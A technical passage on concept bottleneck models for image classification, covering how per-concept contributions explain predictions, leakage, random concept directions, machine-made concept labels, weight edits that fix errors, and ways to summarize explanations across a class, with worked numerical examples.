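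The limit lowers accuracy. At an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues measured 60.3% accuracy on ImageNet for Label-free CBM, compared with about 72% at its usual 25 to 35 weights per class. VLG-CBM reached 73.2% under the same limit.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC limits the concepts available to whole classes rather than the number used in each prediction. A classifier with three classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts in total. A varied class may need many concepts, even though any one photograph needs only a few. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, include peeled ones and ones growing in a field. To compute their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), they rank the concepts by absolute contribution for each image and class, count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total, and average the counts. In the example with 50 positive contributions, which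 add up to 13.0, it takes 47 concepts to reach 95% of the total, or 12.35. A class with 50 nonzero weights could still have a count of 5 if only a few of its concepts were far from zero on each image.

De Santis and colleagues average the count over all classes, including those the classifier rejected. They mention that one can also calculate it for the predicted class alone. That version is more useful for judging an explanation of a prediction.

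They also retrained DN-CBM's head to an average count of 5. With the ResNet-50 backbone, its ImageNet accuracy was 46.7%, compared with the 72.9% that Rao and colleagues reported without such a limit. This suggests that a DN-CBM logit usually sums contributions from many more than five concepts. "Corrosion" and "car" may be the largest contributions to a junkyard photograph's score and still make up a small part of it.

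A short list can also be meaningless. De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with random words, and the classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network with an average count of only 1.5. This can happen because VLG-CBM gets its training labels from an object detector that searches for each concept only in images of the classes for which a language model proposed it. A concept unit can therefore score well in training by recognizing the class itself. Such a classifier would give very short explanations whose parts add up perfectly, but the concept names would be arbitrary.

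Bénard and colleagues call the usual length of such lists "somewhat arbitrary", so they instead display a set of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction. These sets contain about half the concepts the model uses.

### Whether the concepts favor the label over its rival

Schrodi and colleagues published the numbers behind one error in enough detail to check it. Their classifier labeled a photograph of an electric ray "stingray". They list the five largest contributions to each of the two classes, with concept names that they assigned by hand:

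| Concept | Contribution to stingray | Contribution to electric ray | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue/green dots | 1.77 | 0.59 | +1.18 |
| blue dotted ray skin | 1.67 | 0.89 | +0.78 |
| dotted ray skin | −0.93 | 0.62 | −1.56 |
| green | −0.36 | not listed | |
| (no name) | −0.20 | not listed | |
| sand ground | not listed | 0.23 | |
| meadow | not listed | −0.18 | |
| **Sum of the five listed** | **1.94** | **2.15** | **−0.21** |
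| **Logit** | **1.97** | **1.65** | **+0.32** |

The contributions listed for stingray add up to 1.94, close to the class's logit of 1.97. Those listed for electric ray add up to more, so a reader who compared the two lists would expect the classifier to choose "electric ray". But the electric ray's logit is lower than the stingray's because it also includes −0.50 from unlisted terms. These are smaller contributions, the class constant and possibly the offsets missing from the formula.

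Subtracting one class's concept contributions from the other's gives a better explanation. "Dotted ray skin" strongly favors electric ray, but "blue/green dots" and "blue dotted ray skin" together outweigh it. Combined, the three concepts favor stingray by 0.40, close to the actual margin of 0.32. A reader would not have singled them out from either top-five list, because "dotted ray skin" counts for electric ray and against stingray, and only the difference shows how much it matters.

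### What the concept names claim about the picture

Anyone can check the woodpecker photograph for "a red head", but another reason for that label, the absence of "a rosy breast", is harder to assess. Srivastava and colleagues consider such negative reasons less informative, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose 2% of the training photographs showed a rosy breast and the activation were a clean yes or no. Standardizing the activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would turn "yes" into 7 and "no" into −0.14, so the absence of a rosy breast would move the score 49 times less than its presence. A long bar for an absent concept therefore suggests that the activation varies considerably among photographs that all lack the concept, and it is unclear what that variation measures.

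In both Label-free CBM and the classifier by De Santis and colleagues, "NOT" marks a negative activation in charts of single images but a negative weight in class diagrams. In a chart of a single image, the bar for a "NOT" concept can therefore point either way, depending on the sign of the weight.

DN-CBM's explanations for the two junkyard photographs list "corrosion" followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, and Rao and colleagues note that this matches what the photographs show. One list also includes "abandoned", which is a judgment about the scene rather than an object in it.

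For a photograph of a glacier, the concepts include "alps" and "everest". Rao and colleagues describe these as associations with the class and conclude that the classifier's decision depends partly on what a scene looks like. That interpretation is reasonable, but it changes what the explanation means. One can check a photograph for corrosion, but "everest" can contribute to the score of a glacier thousands of kilometers from Nepal, and no part of the picture would confirm or refute it. One can conclude only that the photograph resembles images that CLIP associates with the word.

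These are examples that the designers chose to publish, and they can't show how often activations fit the image.

### An explained decision can be wrong

If the contributions add up to the logit, the chart covers most of it, and the concepts separate the label from its rival, then the explanation correctly describes how the model reached its decision. The decision can still be wrong. For one ImageNet photograph of a hamper, the most active concepts in Label-free CBM included "a laundry basket", "a fishing net" and "made of rope or string". Oikarinen and colleagues judged these activations sound, but the model predicted "shopping basket". In the glacier example, by contrast, the label is right but some of the concepts given as reasons aren't in the picture.

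Explanations for the same label can also differ between two models with nearly equal accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a second list of concepts for ImageNet and trained a new classifier on it. Its accuracy was 71.89%, against an average of 71.95% with the original list. On two randomly chosen photographs, the two classifiers' explanations shared some concepts, such as "wipes" and "toiletries", but differed in others and in the sizes of the contributions. Each explanation can be accurate about its own model without being the one reason why the photograph belongs in its class.

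### Finding the source of an error

Local explanations are most useful when the label is wrong, because they narrow down where to look. Oikarinen and colleagues went through mistakes of their ImageNet model and found four causes:

- **The dataset's label is wrong or ambiguous.** The classifier may have made no real mistake, and there is nothing in it to fix.
- **The concept layer lacks a concept that the task needs.** Telling two species of snake apart, for example, may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. Adding a concept means retraining the concept layer and the head.
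- **An activation is wrong for the image.** A person can correct it by hand for that image.
- **The activations are right but the head's weights are wrong.** A person can edit the weights, which affects every image.

The model called the strainer a "poke bonnet" and wrongly gave the concept "a hat" an activation of 2.70. With a linear head, setting that activation to 0 reduces the bonnet's lead by 2.70 times the difference between the two classes' weights for "a hat". Since this edit corrected the label, the reduction was larger than the lead, and the hat activation was enough to account for the mistake. The edit doesn't show why the network responded to a strainer as if it were a hat. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that everything before the concept layer remains mostly a black box, so this kind of correction works one image at a time.

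In a medical example from De Santis and colleagues, a classifier labeled a skin lesion "basal cell carcinoma" after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero restored the correct diagnosis. An explanation like this gives a dermatologist a specific feature to look for. But the change of label shows only that the concept was decisive, since deleting a correct activation can change a label too. The dermatologist still has to check whether the nests are there.

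For errors in the head, Oikarinen and colleagues choose a concept that is active in the image and matters for the correct class but not for the predicted one. They raise its weight for the correct class and lower it for the predicted class by the same amount $\Delta w$. If the concept's activation is $c_j$, this shifts the difference between the two logits by $2\,\Delta w\, c_j$. To overcome a lead of $\Delta a$ and win by a margin $b$, they need

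$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2\,c_j}$$

For instance, with a lead of 0.6, a desired margin of 0.2 and an activation of 2, each weight would change by 0.2. For the hamper, they chose "made of rope or string", because hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets are.

They made five such edits, which changed ten of the head's 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, raising accuracy on the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set from 71.98% to 72.02%. They affected only ten classes with 500 images in total, and the net gain of 21 raised accuracy on those images by 4.2 percentage points.

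This is good evidence that the explanations identified real faults in the weights, since an edit designed for one photograph also helped with others. The size of the gain is less certain, because the same images may have been used both to select and to score the edits. Oikarinen and colleagues report five edits they had found beneficial, and they recommend checking each edit on validation data. If the five original errors came from the validation set, they also account for five of the 38 corrections.

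Schrodi and colleagues tried to automate the procedure. They gave GPT-4o the misclassified photograph with its top concepts and their weights, and asked for a weight change that would fix the error without affecting other images. The proposed changes were often too strong and made correct predictions wrong. They solved this by scaling the changes down, but chose the scale on the test images, which they say gives the best possible edit. When they chose it on the training images instead, the results were similar and the original error always disappeared, though some edits caused new errors on other images.

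## Whether a concept score measures what its name says

The calculation of contributions starts at the concept layer and takes the activations there as given. The network below that layer produces them, and it is trained only to match certain labels on certain images. If the unit called "red head" responds to the whole bird or to the background, its contribution to "woodpecker" will still be calculated exactly, but it will be the contribution of something other than a red head.

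### Class information inside a concept activation

An activation can track its concept well and also carry information that has nothing to do with the concept, which is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it through mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true presence of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ its activation, and $Y$ the class. Task leakage means that

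$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

so the activation gives away more about the class than the true presence of the concept would. Leakage can also run between concepts, when $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$.

Suppose a classifier must separate red-headed woodpeckers from northern cardinals, which are equally common, and every photograph shows a red head. Knowing that a bird has a red head then gives no information about its species. But suppose the "red head" activation $c$ is 0.9 on every woodpecker and 0.7 on every cardinal. If anything above 0.5 counts as "present", the concept accuracy is 100%, yet the activation also identifies the species. A linear head can compute the woodpecker logit as $10c - 8$ and fix the cardinal logit at 0. The woodpecker logit is then 1 for woodpeckers and −1 for cardinals, so the classifier makes no mistakes.

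For a woodpecker, the local explanation is that "red head" contributes 9.0. The number is right, but cardinals have red heads too, and the label depends entirely on the gap between the woodpecker's activation of 0.9 and the cardinal's 0.7. With the average activation of 0.8 as the baseline, a chart in the style of Label-free CBM would list "NOT a red head" as evidence that a cardinal is not a woodpecker, even though the bird in the photograph has a bright red head.

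Rounding the activations to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example, but it doesn't always help. The usual training labels for the bird dataset give each species its own fixed list of attributes, so a full set of rounded scores can still identify the species.

### Why random concepts can work

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) filled a concept layer with meaningless random directions, froze it, and trained only the linear head. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier with no bottleneck as they added more random directions. Layers built from real concept lists did only marginally better than layers with the same number of random directions. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and a synthetic dataset.

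A case with two features shows how this is possible. Let an image have the features $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and let an ordinary classifier score a class as $2a_1 - a_2 = 5$. Now define two arbitrary concepts, $c_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1 - a_2$, and call them "corrosion" and "teapot". Their activations are 4 and 2. Since $a_1$ is half the sum of the activations and $a_2$ half their difference, a head can recover both features, and the same class score becomes

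$$0.5\,c_1 + 1.5\,c_2 = 2 + 3 = 5$$

The explanation would be that "teapot" contributes 3 and "corrosion" contributes 2. These add up exactly on every image, and the words mean nothing.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the general version for features that lie in a flat subspace of dimension $m$. Write the features as $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $z$ has $m$ entries. Let $P$ be a matrix of $K$ random directions, so that the activations are $c = Pa$. If $K$ is at least $m$, the matrix $PU$ almost surely has a left inverse $(PU)^{\dagger}$, and therefore

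$$a = U (PU)^{\dagger} c$$

If the original classifier had weights $W$, a linear head with weights $W U (PU)^{\dagger}$ gives exactly the same logits. Features that lie on a curved surface need more random directions and possibly a nonlinear head. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only logarithmically with the number of features. Srivastava and colleagues had already proved that the expected error falls to zero as the number of random concepts approaches the number of features.

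High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything. Limiting the number of weights per class makes it harder to reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts, because rebuilding the features usually takes many random directions at once. This limit does not help when the concept units have learned to recognize classes, as in the bird classifier that De Santis and colleagues trained with random words.

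### Concepts learned from other images

Few datasets come with concept labels, so some methods learn each concept from a separate labeled dataset and then apply it to the images they classify. The concept means the same thing in both datasets, but the images may look different, a problem known as covariate shift. For example, a model that learned "striped" from images of fabric may not recognize the stripes on a fish.

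To measure the damage, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects such as "red striped square" in which the true concepts are known. The task was to classify images of a single object, where guessing would be right about 3% of the time. They trained the concept layer in different ways and tested each version with two heads. One head learned to predict classes from the activations, as usual. The other applied the correct rule for getting classes from true concepts, so it could succeed only if the activations represented the concepts they were named after.

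| Source of the concept training | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, learned head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
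| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed in the learned head's accuracy. With concepts learned from abstract patterns, the head classified every object correctly, while the correct rule was 21% accurate. These concepts were 98% accurate on the patterns themselves, so testing them on the teaching data would not have revealed the problem either.

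The second row suggests that concept accuracy can be a misleading measure. It fell to 70%, but the correct rule still worked almost perfectly, and the learned directions were nearly parallel to the true ones. Most likely the activations ranked the images correctly and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place. A linear head can correct for a misplaced cut-off with its constant term.

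For real tasks, where nobody knows the true concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a test that needs no concept labels for the task images. They train a simple classifier to tell the teaching images from the task images by their features. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the two sets is roughly

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

A theorem from the study of domain shift then limits the concept error on the task images to the sum of the error on the teaching images, $\hat d / 2$, and terms that they treat as constant or negligible. This guarantee is weak. If the classifier separates the two sets with 10% error, $\hat d/2$ is 0.8, and the concept error could be up to 80 percentage points higher. The distance was more useful for ranking datasets. Its correlation with the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 when they compared the bird photographs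 with Broden, a popular collection of labeled concepts, though that comparison had only two datasets to pair. In 2023, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, had reported trouble from the choice of concept dataset, and the distance gives a way to anticipate it.

DN-CBM also learns its concepts on one collection, CC3M, and uses them on others. Rao and colleagues picked units whose names fitted well and looked at the images that most strongly activated them in four datasets. The images matched the names in all four. The unit "asleep", for example, responded to sleeping animals of different species. Because of how the units were picked, this shows that concepts can keep their meaning across datasets, but not how many do.

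### Mistakes in machine-made labels

Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM avoid covariate shift by having another model label the task's own images. That model makes mistakes, and the pattern of the mistakes can matter more than their number. If the labeling model marks "boat" in every photograph that contains water, water predicts the label perfectly and the concept layer learns to detect water. If it instead got a quarter of the labels wrong at random, nothing in the images would predict the mistakes, and the concept layer would still do best by detecting boats.

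Schmalwasser and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let $\tilde c_k(x)$ be the machine's label for concept $k$ on image $x$, $c^*_k(x)$ the true label, and $f_j(x)$ the value of backbone feature $j$. For standard linear concept layers, they show that machine labels teach the same concept as true labels if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k(x) - c^*_k(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

for every feature. Mistakes do no harm if they are unrelated to the features.

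Random flips don't quite meet this condition, because a flip always lowers the label when the concept is present and raises it when the concept is absent. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. The activations are closer together but still in the right order, and the head can compensate with larger weights. In the Elements experiment, concept accuracy was still 98% after such flips, compared with 56% and 58% for labels from CLIP and DINOv3.

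Grounding DINO, the object detector behind VLG-CBM, reached 85% concept accuracy but only 4% class accuracy under the correct rule. It seldom detected the concepts. A low activation is correct whenever its concept is absent, which probably accounts for much of the 85%, but a list of absent concepts is not enough to identify a red striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the missed detections to the images, which show geometric shapes on white backgrounds, whereas the detector was trained on natural photographs. The problem may well be smaller on ordinary photographs.

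The problem occurs on the bird photographs as well as on shapes, since the mistakes of all three labeling models correlated with the backbone's features there too. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the strength of this correlation to choose between labeling models. On Elements it was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142), then CLIP (0.152), then DINOv3 (0.155). But under the correct rule the order was reversed, with DINOv3 best and Grounding DINO far behind. The correlation can show that mistakes are systematic, but it is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

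### Whether "beak" depends on the beak

A concept score can be correct for a photograph and still come from the wrong part of it. CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, is useful for checking this because it includes the positions of 15 body parts. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels behind individual concepts and found that for some, such as wing pattern, the maps covered the whole bird. Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight backbones and found that with every one, the maps for most concepts peaked away from the right body part. When Raman and colleagues (2025) masked parts of the image, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether they hid the relevant region or an irrelevant one. Jeon and colleagues deleted the region that showed the concept, and the scores of label-free models kept 87–90% of their value.

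Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, review these studies and then ask what the reported accuracies rest on. They start with the labels. Concept models usually train on the majority attributes of each species, and these agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. If the annotators were right, a concept layer that went only by what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% on the species-level labels. The concept bottleneck model in the audit scored 94.8%. To do so, it had to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture. (Each photograph had a single annotator, so some of the disagreement is human error, but agreement rose only to 84% when they counted just the most confident annotations.)

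Next, they trained classifiers on the true annotations, without any images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas common concept models exceed 70%. A model could score above 37.5% using the same attributes, because the annotations are noisy and yes-or-no labels omit degrees of evidence that an image can show. Still, much of the concept models' accuracy must come from something other than the annotated attributes.

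Concept embedding models, a popular variant, show one score per concept but pass a whole vector per concept to the head, so some information bypasses the displayed scores. With labels for individual photographs, such a model reached 67.5% accuracy. A linear classifier that received only its displayed scores reached 52.2%, and one that received the hidden vectors reached 68.6%. Contributions calculated from the displayed scores therefore could not fully account for the model's predictions. With the ordinary bottleneck model, the displayed scores recovered almost all of the accuracy.

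The rest of the extra information is in the scores themselves. To trace it, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each score could draw on and measured how accurately a linear classifier predicted the species from the frozen scores. Accuracy was 72% with a ResNet-50, whose features can take in the whole bird. With BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square of the image, it fell to 43% for squares 33 pixels wide, 32% for 17 and 16% for 9.

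Small squares also cut off shapes and patterns that belong to the concepts, so part of this fall is not evidence of leakage. Concept accuracy fell too, from 95.8% with the ResNet-50 to 90.4%, 84.0% and 76.2%. The first step is the strongest evidence of leakage, because concept accuracy fell by about 5 points while species accuracy fell by about 29. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the backbone may change more than the field of view.

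They also trained the concept layer on the species and concept labels together. With the 33-pixel squares, the concept scores then predicted species better (55% accuracy, up from 43%) but measured their own concepts less accurately (70.6%, down from 90.4%).

Small squares let one trace each score to the exact patch that produced it. After training on species-level labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly came from the head. Since all photographs of a species share the same labels, whatever identifies the species also predicts the color of its wings, and the head identifies the species best. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46%, but the figures for tail and leg concepts stayed below 10%.

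Finally, they blurred the body part that each concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the drop from blurring a random area. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the part mattered to the decision, but the score that should have reflected its loss hardly changed.

### When only the word is wrong

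A unit may respond consistently to one visible thing and still have the wrong name. This can happen in DN-CBM because it gives each unit the nearest word on a list, however far away that word is. If "corrosion" were missing from the list, the unit now called "corrosion" would get the next closest word, perhaps the name of something that often rusts.

Rao and colleagues found that names become less accurate as the similarity between the word's vector and the unit's vector falls. They conclude that a larger vocabulary would improve the names considerably. It would not fix every name, because people who rated the images found that those activating poorly matched units also have less in common with one another. Some of these units may have no right word. The naming step already computes the similarity, so a chart could show it next to each name.

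### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga considers the usual opposition to leakage a mistake. Concept lists are almost never complete, and a classifier that has no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognize reptiles. A model with an incomplete list can be accurate only if information from outside the list reaches the head. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the list lacks ("sufficiency") and the information about each named concept sits in the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects that concept ("localization"). To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong class predictions made after all concepts have been set to their true values.

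The main example is a bird classifier that uses only 22 of the 112 attributes, plus 500 unnamed activations. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model with the same 22 attributes and minimal leakage. The two models detected the attributes about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as two low-leakage models share when trained from different random starting values. Without the added penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

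The defense includes the concessions that a leaky model explains its predictions only in part, and that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to the first point that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list.

That reply doesn't hold for contributions. In a linear model without leakage, the named concepts account for the entire logit apart from the constant, however short the list is. The model may capture little about birds, but its chart can show everything that went into the decision. In the leaky model, 500 of the 522 terms have no name. The overlap in the largest weights doesn't measure how much of each logit the unnamed terms supply, and a 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that they often determine the label.

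A chart can show the unnamed information as one extra bar if that information has its own units, but not if it leaks into a named activation. In the woodpecker example, the chart cannot show how much of the 0.9 is due to the red head and how much to the species.

The two conditions, localization and sufficiency, are also too weak to guarantee that correcting a concept improves predictions. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that a correction can make predictions arbitrarily worse even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because the unnamed activations may have adjusted to the concept layer's mistakes. Suppose "red head" comes out 0.3 too low in dark photographs and the unnamed units have learned to compensate. If a person corrects the "red head"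 activation, the unnamed units still add the compensation, and the class score overshoots.

In practice, people correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. With the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, predictions were slightly better on average once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the sequences, predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty on any single correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the harm was small, but it also matters for explanations. Because a prediction can get worse when a concept's activation becomes more accurate, the size of a concept's contribution does not reliably indicate how the prediction would change if the concept had its true value.

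### What each fault does to an explanation

A reader can compare a local explanation with its photograph, but a class-level explanation averages contributions over many images, so it has no single photograph to compare with. Averaging reduces random errors. If a contribution is typically off by 0.5 in a random direction, the average over 100 images is off by only about 0.05. But an error of 0.5 that recurs in every image of the class stays at 0.5, and most faults in concept scores recur.

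| Fault | Local explanation | Class-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A concept can rank high on a photograph that doesn't show it, such as "black wings" for a crow with hidden wings. | The leaked part is common to the class, so it survives averaging. The list describes a typical member of the class. |
| Random directions | Arbitrary words receive exact contributions. | The ranking is just as arbitrary, but it is stable and can look trustworthy. |
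| Covariate shift | Errors are most likely on photographs that look unlike the teaching images. | Some classes get wrong rankings while others are sound. |
| Systematic label mistakes | "Boat" contributes on a lake without boats, and a careful reader may notice. | "Boat" ranks high for "lake", which looks reasonable. |
| Wrong location | The concept is in the photograph, so the explanation looks right. | The list is true of the species but isn't what the classifier went by. |
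| Wrong name | The number belongs to a different visible property. | The same wrong word appears, and renaming the unit repairs both explanations. |

A concept score based on the wrong part of the image is the hardest fault to catch by eye. If a bird has a red wing and "red wing" has the longest bar, the explanation will look right even when the score was based on the bird's head. To find out, someone would have to blur the wing and see whether the score falls.

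## Averaging contributions into an explanation of a class

A class-level explanation in DN-CBM is an average of explanations of single predictions. For the class "cliff", Rao and colleagues average each concept's contribution to the "cliff" logit over the validation photographs of cliffs and show the concepts with the highest averages.

With a linear head, this average has a simple form. Suppose class $k$ has $n$ images, and let $c_j^{(i)}$ be the activation of concept $j$ on image $i$. The weight is the same for every image, so it can move outside the sum:

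$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{kj}\,c_j^{(i)} = w_{kj}\,\bar c_{kj}$$

Here $\bar c_{kj}$ is the concept's mean activation over the images of the class. Adding up the averages of all $M$ concepts and the constant gives the mean logit:

$$b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_{kj}\,\bar c_{kj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_k^{(i)}$$

The averages therefore account for the mean logit as exactly as local contributions account for a single logit, but not for the mean probability.

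When a head uses curves instead of weights, the average contributions still add up to the mean logit, but a concept's average contribution can differ from the height of its curve at the mean activation. Suppose a curve is 0 for activations below 1 and 2 for activations above 1. If half the images have an activation of 0 and half have 4, the average contribution is 1, but the curve's height at the mean activation of 2 is 2.

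In DN-CBM, activations are never negative and mostly zero. A concept's mean activation is therefore the share of images where it is active multiplied by its mean activation on those images. An average contribution of 0.3 can come from a concept that adds 0.3 to the logit for every photograph, or 3.0 for only one in ten.

### An average that fits no photograph

The difference matters when someone uses the class list to explain a particular image. The table gives the contributions to "junkyard" for a constructed class of ten photographs, one with a watermark. The activations are standardized, so a contribution of 0 means the concept is at its training average. The head has no constant term.

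| Photographs | Corrosion | Tractor | Watermark | Car | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 to 8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **Average** | **1.6** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0** | **2.3** |

In the class-level explanation, "corrosion" contributes most, well ahead of "tractor" and "watermark". This is wrong for photograph 9, where corrosion contributes nothing and the watermark contributes more than any concept does in any other photograph. Without the watermark, the logit for photograph 9 would fall from 2.4 to −0.6.

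The average contribution of "car" is 0 because it raises the logit by 1.0 in five of the ten photographs and lowers it by 1.0 in the other five, which have less car than the average training image. In photograph 10, "car" is the largest contribution.

These averages are correct. They add up to the mean logit of 2.3, and corrosion usually drives the class. But even an exact class average does not explain an individual image, so explaining photograph 9 requires calculating the contributions for that photograph.

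Averaging heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter to a prediction, causes a similar problem. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network that recognizes some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the heatmaps highlights only the center of the image. Averaging concept contributions loses less information, because sails count as the same concept wherever they appear in the image, but it still blends ships recognized by their sails with ships recognized by their bows.

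### Other summaries of a class

The average contribution is one way to summarize a class, and other summaries can rank the same concepts differently. Suppose the junkyard weights in the constructed class are 1.5 for the watermark, 1.0 for corrosion, 0.5 for the car and 0.4 for the tractor.

The simplest alternative is to list the weights. Oikarinen and colleagues draw them as lines between concepts and classes, with thicker lines for larger weights. They leave out weights with an absolute value of 0.05 or less, and the largest weights are usually between 0.5 and 1. Besides the diagram for "orange" and "lemon", they show one for two Places365 classes, "mountain" and "mountain snowy". "A high elevation" supports both, concepts related to snow and ice support "mountain snowy", and "lava" and "crater" support "mountain".

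A weight doesn't depend on how often its concept is active. Most mountain photographs presumably show no lava, so "lava" could have a thick line in the diagram and a small average contribution. In the constructed class, the watermark has the largest weight even though it appears in only one photograph. A list of weights is therefore useful for finding shortcuts that are rare in the available images, but the weights are comparable only if the activations share a common scale. Label-free CBM standardizes the activations, so each weight is the effect of one standard deviation. In DN-CBM, where the activations apparently keep their original scales, a large weight may only compensate for activations that are always small.

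With a linear head, the same weights apply to every image. In other models, a feature's effect can vary from case to case, and a single list of weights can hide this. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, predicted the fuel economy of cars from eight features. One sparse linear model for all cars gave the number of cylinders a weight of zero. When they fitted a separate linear model for each car, guided by a more flexible model, the number of cylinders mattered among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient. The separate models also had about half the squared error (5.59 against 10.81).

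Aysel and colleagues compare three summaries for each class: the weights, the mean activations, and the product of the two, which is the average contribution. The mean activation alone describes what the concept layer detects in images of the class, whether or not the head uses it.

Averaging the absolute values of the contributions prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling. In the constructed class, "car" then rises from last place to second, with a mean absolute contribution of 1.0. This average shows which concepts move the score most, but not in which direction. It adds little for DN-CBM, where all of a concept's contributions to a class have the same sign.

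One can also count how often a concept is among the largest few contributions. "Car" is among the top two by absolute size in all ten photographs, "corrosion" in eight, and "tractor" and "watermark" in one each. A reader can use these counts to predict which concepts will be prominent in the local explanations. The counts depend on the cut-off, and they don't distinguish a concept that barely ranks second from one that ranks second by a wide margin.

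The oldest of these summaries is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for networks without a concept layer. Like Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, it represents a concept by a direction $v_C$ in the network's features. For each image of the class, it then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score. The result is the share of images for which it would:

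$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{ v_C^{\top}\,\nabla h_k(a^{(i)}) > 0 \big\}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ are the features of image $i$, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network. A score of 90% means that a little more of the concept would raise the class score in nine images out of ten. The score does not measure whether the concept is present in those images or how large the effect is.

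With a linear head, the logit changes with a concept's activation at a rate equal to the concept's weight, which is the same for every image. The share of images where this rate is positive is therefore 100% for a positive weight and 0% for a negative one. All four concepts in the constructed class get 100%, including a watermark that nine of the photographs lack. In deeper networks the share can take any value, but *CRAFT* (2023) objects that gradients in neural networks are noisy, and noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output.

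| Summary | Question it addresses | Order in the ten photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | What would move the score most if it were active? | watermark, corrosion, car, tractor |
| Mean activation | What does the concept layer detect in the class? | corrosion, tractor, watermark, car |
| Mean contribution | What makes up the average score? | corrosion, tractor, watermark, car |
| Mean absolute contribution | What moves the score most, up or down? | corrosion, car, tractor, watermark |
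| Times in the top two | What will readers find in the local explanations? | car, corrosion, then tractor and watermark tied |
| TCAV share | In how many images would more of the concept raise the score? | all tied |

### Typical and distinctive concepts

A concept can have a high average contribution to a class without helping the classifier recognize that class. Suppose "sky" has a junkyard weight of 0.5 and a mean activation of 2.0 on junkyard photographs. Measured from zero, its average contribution is 1.0, which could put it near the top of the list. If its mean activation over all training photographs is also 2.0, sky adds the same average of 1.0 to the junkyard logit across all of them, so it is typical of junkyard photographs but doesn't help distinguish them from the rest.

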